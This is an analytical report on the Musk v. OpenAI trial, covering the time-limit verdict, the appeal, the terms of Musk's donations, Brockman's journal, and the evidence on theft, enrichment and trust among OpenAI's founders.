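Musk answered that his understanding had changed in three phases. He said he realised only around the end of 2022, as Microsoft prepared its largest investment, that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. He had not objected to the 2019 company, because it capped what investors could earn. He also testified that Altman had reassured him. According to Subburam, Altman told Musk in 2019 that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", and texted him after the 2020 tweet that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit.

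This argument was reasonable, because a donor may dislike a charity's business partner without suspecting that anyone has misused his gift, and Musk's tweet followed a licensing deal rather than a transfer of the charity's property. Before trial, Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because she thought the two accounts raised a factual dispute that a jury should settle.

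But the tweet is hard to explain away, because "captured by Microsoft" comes close to what Musk alleged in court four years later. A reassuring text from Altman might have eased Musk's suspicion, but it also shows that Musk had voiced it.

The account of the harm from Musk's own side further weakened his claim. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that after 2019 OpenAI treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. The more damage that move did, the clearer it was that the harm came before August 2021. But if Musk called the 2019 arrangement acceptable, he gave up a large part of his story about how the charity lost its assets. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had also said before the trial that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the one in 2025.

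That left the 2023 investment as the decisive event. The profit caps apparently stayed in place after it, so it marked less of a change than Musk needed. It may still have harmed the charity in other ways, such as by giving Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology.

#### Did unjust enrichment have a different limit?

Sources disagree on the time limits for Musk's claims. The Ringer (2026) reports two years for breach of charitable trust and three for unjust enrichment. It probably swapped the two, since the Daily Journal gives three years for the charitable trust claim. A two-year limit on unjust enrichment would have moved the cutoff date for that claim to 5 August 2022. But MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) says the verdict form used August 2021 for every claim against OpenAI's side and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

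The difference between the two time limits would hardly have mattered. OpenAI's main evidence dates from 2020 or earlier, which would make Musk's claim too late under either limit. If the jury had believed that he first learned of the harm at the end of 2022, his claim would have been on time under both.

### "Calendar technicality" or "substantive"?

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality", which understates the delay. He sued about three years late if his claim arose in 2018, and one year late if it arose with the September 2020 tweet. To reach its verdict, the jury also had to consider his explanation for the delay, and all nine members rejected it.

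In another post, quoted in WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he went further and said the judge had given people a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years". But the discovery rule exists to protect people from wrongs that someone has kept quiet. Musk lost because the jury thought he had known, or should have suspected, what was going on.

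William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, replied that the decision was "substantive". He was right that it depended on disputed evidence about what Musk knew. Savitt also gave the jury a good reason for having deadlines, which is that evidence disappears and people forget. He said his team had counted between 150 and 200 answers such as "I don't recall" during the trial, nearly all from Musk's side. But much of the important evidence was in emails, texts and a journal, which had survived.

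But Savitt then claimed more than the jury had found. He told reporters the jury had found that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jury answered no question about Musk's motive, and it skipped the question on unclean hands, the defence closest to that issue. Savitt also said the jurors had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts", and described OpenAI as a mission-driven nonprofit. The jurors had rejected only Musk's account of the timing, and they made no finding on OpenAI's mission.

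### What the verdict leaves open

Unless Musk wins on appeal, he can't use these claims to recover money, remove Altman and Brockman or undo the restructuring. The decision removed a serious risk for potential buyers of OpenAI's shares.

The verdict left open whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, a question Gonzalez Rogers had called a toss-up. OpenAI (2025) had requested judgment without a trial in October 2025, arguing that Musk lacked standing to enforce a trust even if one existed. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers let the trust claim go to trial, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the verdict also did not establish whether donors to a nonprofit AI lab can challenge its conversion in this way.

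Others could still bring a complaint on the charity's behalf. The jury's finding concerned what Musk knew and when, and it does not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties to his suit. California's attorney general had declined to join the suit. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites the case as evidence that private individuals are a poor means of enforcing a nonprofit's obligations.

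Part of the lawsuit is also unfinished. The judge had set an early trial for the three claims, and Musk's other claims and the counterclaims against him were still pending when that trial ended, according to Local News Matters.

### Where the appeal stands

On the day of the verdict, Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's headline said "appeals", but its report describes only his announcement, and at the end of August PYMNTS still described the appeal as something he planned. No known report up to early December 2026 mentions a written final judgment, a motion for a new trial or a Ninth Circuit case number, so it is unclear whether he has filed the appeal.

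The unfinished claims may explain the silence about an appeal. A losing party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved the whole case, though a judge may enter a separate final judgment on the finished part. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest. If she has not given it, the usual 30 days for filing an appeal may not have started.

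Musk's appeal, once it begins, will be hard to win. Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much when she noted that whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, according to a Reuters report that Goldman cites. Appeals judges read a transcript and don't see the witnesses, so they largely leave it to the trial court to decide whom to believe. Because the jury was advisory, the appeals court would review the judge's own finding, and under the federal rules it may set that finding aside only if it is clearly erroneous. If the evidence reasonably supports two accounts, her choice between them stands.

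In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said it is "a very rare circumstance" for anyone to be able to appeal a ruling that a claim was filed too late, because the time limit is usually a clear rule.

Musk would have a better chance if he argued that the court made a legal error, because appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves. He might argue that the jury instructions gave too little weight to Altman's reassurances, or that each later transaction was a new breach with its own three-year time limit. But The Ringer found no sign that the jury had received improper instructions, and both sides had agreed in advance that the jurors should consider the time limit first.

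Gonzalez Rogers said in May that she would issue a brief written ruling. If it doesn't adequately explain her factual findings, the Ninth Circuit could ask her for more, but she could then reach the same result. Even if Musk won completely on the deadline, the case would probably only go back to Oakland, where he would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust, that OpenAI's leaders broke it, and that he is entitled to enforce it.

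## What does the trial evidence say about theft and trust?

The trial evidence gives real support to the charge that Altman and Brockman were not fully open with Musk in late 2017, but much less to the charge that they stole a charity. It also shows that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI, provided he controlled it. The best evidence for the theft charge concerns 2019, when OpenAI moved nearly everything its nonprofit had built into the new company.

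Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had appeared. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", but the jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time. The emails, texts and journal entries are better evidence than what witnesses remembered nine years later, though each side chose which ones to show.

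### What Musk gave, and on what terms

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, a figure he confirmed under cross-examination, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had used the same figure in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk gave about $25 million in 2016 and 2017, mostly in quarterly gifts of $5 million. The other $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020.

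The Next Web puts Musk's gifts between 2015 and 2017 at $44 million. Fortune (2025) reported that one of his lawyers had earlier given a figure of about $45 million. Neither figure matches the payments in the court's order, and no known source explains the difference.

In February 2016 Musk agreed to contribute $20 million a year for three years, according to an email chain in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the exhibits. He gave $38 million, a little under two thirds of that. Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, pressed him on the gap between the $38 million and the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI announced in 2015. Musk answered that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and said, "Without me, it would not exist." He has a point, because he supplied more than a quarter of the about $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI told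 the court it received between 2016 and 2020, and most of his share came early.

The terms of the gifts matter more than the amount. Gonzalez Rogers explained that a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can create a trust that a court can enforce, but a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't. In pretrial testimony, Musk said he had set two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit.

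Musk can point to an email from October 2015, before OpenAI's launch, in which Altman proposed that Musk commit $100 million. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". The nonprofit's founding certificate also ruled out running it "for the private gain of any person".

But Musk signed no agreement with OpenAI that set those conditions. When Gonzalez Rogers asked in 2025 why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, his lawyer Marc Toberoff replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". The records describe his monthly payments from 2017 to 2020 as "general support", and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk therefore had no charitable trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public.

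Musk also gave the money indirectly, through YC.org, a charity linked to the startup investor Y Combinator, and through charitable accounts at Vanguard and Fidelity. These organisations became the money's owners and passed it on to OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk had legally given it nothing and so had no right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this because Musk had advised the organisations to give the money to OpenAI and they had done so. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached conditions.

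OpenAI has the stronger argument here. Musk plausibly gave because OpenAI was a nonprofit, but expecting a charity to remain one is different from making that a condition of the gift. He also knew that terms mattered. In August 2016, when a technology company offered OpenAI free computing power, he wrote to Altman, "Gifts are only as good as the T&C." He had a family office and lawyers, and could have put his own terms in a letter.

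### The for-profit that Musk wanted

By the summer of 2017, the founders agreed that donations would not pay for the computers they needed. The exhibits and the emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start. In these messages, "B Corp" means a public benefit corporation.

| Date | What Musk wrote |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | A standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better |
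| December 2016 | Making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" |
| July 2017 | China's plans for AI were perhaps "another reason to change course" |
| September 2017 | "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp" |
| 20 September 2017 | The others should leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" |
| Early 2018 | Tesla was "the only path" that might compete with Google |

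In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". A day later, OpenAI published a longer extract from the call notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In it, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that "is B-corp or C-corp or something". He adds that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". This was roughly the arrangement he later sued over, although he left open how much the nonprofit would own or control.

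The founders fell out over who would run the company. A proposed share table gave Musk 51.2 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16. He also told the jury that new investors would soon have diluted his majority. Sutskever testified that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

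On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted, in a passage that helps Musk's case, that they had kept quiet about control because they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He later told the jury that the others had gone back on an agreement and wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves.

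In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI, suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the idea to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right. They refused, and Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. That December he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" or they should "forget it".

This evidence badly weakens the claim that creating a for-profit company was itself a betrayal of Musk. Musk answered at trial that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". That position is coherent but hard to reconcile with his proposal to merge the nonprofit's work into Tesla, a public company with a duty to its shareholders.

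The negotiations don't settle whether Musk's co-founders misled him afterwards. Altman replied to his "final straw" email that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". These messages expressed support for the nonprofit and an intention to try to keep it, but none made the firm commitment Musk had asked for. They could still have misled him if the sender was making other plans.

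### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private notes are Musk's best evidence that his co-founders were making other plans. In August or September 2017 (accounts differ on the month), Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

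Brockman wrote the November entry, which became Exhibit 161, before and after an important meeting with Musk, according to WSJ's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. It begins with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman discussing what to do. Sutskever could be happy with the nonprofit, and Altman preferred to keep Musk involved. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp".

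He then worked out what to tell Musk. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He thought they should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. A few lines later he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a "very nasty fight" if they went for-profit, and wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

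At the meeting, Musk doubted that they could raise the money as a nonprofit but encouraged them to try. Brockman wrote that it was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". He then added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", which he explained as "to convert to a b-corp without him". He called that "pretty morally bankrupt" and wrote of Musk that "he's really not an idiot".

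Brockman therefore used the words "steal" and "morally bankrupt" to explain why he should not do something, 16 months before OpenAI announced its for-profit company. The entry is not a confession, though it may look like one to someone who remembers only those words. Brockman also had in mind a theft from Musk, while Musk publicly alleges a theft from a charity. And OpenAI did not do quite what Brockman described. Musk had left the board voluntarily by the time it set up the company, and the nonprofit stayed in place above the company.

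But OpenAI's defence of the entry is too generous. It argues that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, and that Musk and his staff knew Brockman preferred a B-corp. The first point fits the text well, but the second is harder to reconcile with Brockman's expectation that Musk could "correctly" complain of dishonesty about their "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". Musk would have had no grounds for that complaint if he had already known. Days after the meeting, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

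Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive, though at that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour. At the trial, Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). That may be literally true, but the journal suggests that he avoided the word "committed" because he knew he wasn't committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

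Even a proven deception would have cost Musk much less than $38 million. His adviser Jared Birchall held back the quarterly gift in August 2017, with Musk's approval, before any of these assurances. After leaving the board, Musk gave just under $10 million, all towards the office, and that is roughly the sum he might have paid because Altman and Brockman misled him.

OpenAI also told Musk a good deal about its plan once it had one. On 31 August 2018 Altman emailed him the terms of the proposed company, and Birchall, who saw them the same day, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". The Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck told PBS that Musk said he had read only the first page of certain documents sent to him. In Musk's favour, Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had handed over.

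### Who became rich?

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested no money of his own. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, his stake is about 3.5 per cent of the company.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the journal's "$1B" with the $30 billion. According to Local News Matters, Brockman said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. Brockman also said the nonprofit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

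The exchange hurt Brockman mostly because of how it looked. Founders of successful companies commonly own several per cent, and Brockman had worked at this one for more than ten years. The sum is startling because OpenAI grew so much, which does not show that the shares were an unfair reward when he received them. Still, he agreed on the stand that he owed duties to the nonprofit, so it matters who decided how many shares he got, and neither side established this in the reported questioning.

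His other investments raise sharper questions about conflicts of interest, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) describes:

- Brockman owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. OpenAI has since agreed to spend heavily on Cerebras chips.
- He has a stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion startup in which Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because it and OpenAI were looking to work together.
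- In 2017 Altman gave him a share of Altman's family office, then worth $10 million.

Birchall learned of the last arrangement from Altman and warned Musk that it might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the warning to Brockman with two question marks. When asked at trial about his loyalty, Brockman said he wasn't sure he would put it that way. These holdings gave both men reasons to favour certain deals, but they would amount to taking from the charity only if OpenAI overpaid or chose a worse supplier because of them. The reported testimony doesn't show that.

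The case against Altman is weaker. Quartz (2026) reported that he says he owns no part of OpenAI. He told Musk privately in August 2018 that he would probably take no equity, though he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. In October 2022 he texted Musk that he had none "and never have". Apart from Altman's investment in Helion, the reported evidence of enrichment is mainly about Brockman.

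Altman also wrote in his 2022 text that OpenAI had offered Musk shares when it set up the capped-profit company, and that they were still available. Musk had turned them down. The offer makes a plot to cheat him of his share less plausible, although giving Musk shares would not have helped the charity.

### Was Altman honest with his colleagues?

Musk's side spent hours on Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed him, testified about the decision. They lost their seats when he returned, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about the testimony of Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. De Vynck summarized the testimony of former directors and executives as saying that Altman "is manipulative" and had shown a pattern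 of lying.

Sutskever's evidence carries particular weight because he had no obvious reason to help Musk, whose demands he had resisted in 2017. The Next Web reports that he had spent months collecting examples of what he considered deception by Altman. He signed the letter asking for Altman's return, but he told the court he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature doesn't show that his opinion of Altman had changed.

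The Next Web reported that five witnesses called Altman dishonest, and that he admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie". Most people could truthfully say the same, and the answer neither establishes nor disproves a pattern of dishonesty. Altman's current directors and investors support him, but De Vynck noted that they are "all making a lot of money", so their support is better evidence of his results than of his honesty.

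Doubts about Altman also go back well before 2023. In the September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever told him they hadn't "been able to fully trust" his judgements. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation".

This testimony is Musk's strongest evidence on trust. So many people who had worked closely with Altman said similar things that there is good reason to be cautious about accepting his word on a disputed conversation. But the testimony proves little about the charity, because misleading the board in 2023 would not show that Altman stole anything in 2019. It also does little to undermine OpenAI's account of the Cursor contract. SpaceX now owns Cursor and can read that contract, and Musk did not dispute OpenAI's description of it in the remarks the press quoted.

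### Musk's own conduct

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had used the nonprofit as a source of staff for his own companies while he was still one of its directors. In June 2017, after hiring Karpathy for Tesla, he wrote that the "OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That October he told a Neuralink co-founder to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI". When Musk was leaving the board in February 2018, Zilis, who later joined it herself, asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He answered "Close and friendly", and added that they would try to move three or four people to Tesla.

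Musk replied in court, "I believe it's a free world." Researchers may work where they like, but a charity's director owes it more loyalty than an outsider does. OpenAI also says that in early 2017 Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's Autopilot software, and that Sutskever, Brockman and others spent significant time on it. If that is right, Musk used a charity's staff to benefit a for-profit company, which is close to what he accuses Altman and Brockman of doing.

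The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Musk sued to hurt a competitor. He founded xAI in March 2023 and first sued less than a year later. In February 2025, with the lawsuit under way, he asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about "bidding on the OpenAI IP", and xAI and other investors then offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets. A high bid could have helped the charity by showing what its assets were worth, but it could also have given xAI control of OpenAI's technology.

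Two days before the trial opened, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims, Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The message suggests Musk wanted to punish the two men in public, whatever he hoped to win for the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers kept it from the jury because OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was on the stand.

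But Musk was already complaining in October 2022, five months before he founded xAI, when he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". He also asked that any damages go to the nonprofit, although removing Altman and undoing the restructuring would have helped xAI no matter who got the money. He probably both believed his grievance and wanted to slow down a competitor, and the second motive wouldn't make the accusation false.

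Other evidence bears on whether Musk is a reliable champion of charities. In 2023 he said he had given OpenAI $100 million, more than two and a half times the true figure. His own foundation failed four years in a row to give away the 5 per cent of its assets that the law requires, according to Roytburg (2026). He also agreed on the stand that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI carries that risk. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that California's attorney general refused to grant him and Zilis relator status, which lets a private person bring a case in the state's name.

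### The museum and the gift shop

Molo's comparison of OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos is more accurate than OpenAI's supporters may like. A museum may run a shop to pay its bills, as Musk accepted, but it may not let the shop take the collection. In 2019, after creating the for-profit company, OpenAI transferred to it all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property they had developed. The witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf before the trial gave this account, so it isn't just Musk's version.

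In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In 2022 OpenAI shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that was partly meant to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI gave up that aim only in 2025, under pressure from two attorneys general.

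The Picasso comparison misrepresents what the nonprofit owned. A Picasso is already worth a fortune when the shop takes it. In early 2019, OpenAI had a program that played the video game Dota 2, a robotic hand and an early language model. It built ChatGPT later, with billions from Microsoft, compared with $133 million in donations. Much of OpenAI's value in 2019 lay in its researchers, whom no charity can own. If they had all resigned and started their own company, the nonprofit would have kept its patents and code but lost most of what made them useful.

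"Selling" is also misleading, because the museum still owned part of the shop and appointed its managers. So the question is whether the nonprofit got enough in return. In 2019 the nonprofit kept control and a right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI's witness said those caps totaled "north of $250 billion", which was so high that Musk's side called the limit "illusory". But OpenAI has grown so fast that the right might have become extremely valuable.

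Whether the nonprofit lost value in the October 2025 exchange depends on that total. It gave up its old claim for a stake worth $130 billion in a company worth about $500 billion. If the caps still came to $250 billion, the old claim would have covered the other $250 billion, nearly twice the value of the new stake. If the caps had grown to $370 billion, the claim and the stake would have been worth the same. The caps may well have grown that much, because Microsoft's investments in 2021 and 2023 alone gave it rights to as much as $72 billion, and other investors had joined too. This comparison is rough, because the caps limited payments over many years while a valuation estimates what future payments are worth today, and OpenAI might never have reached $500 billion under the caps.
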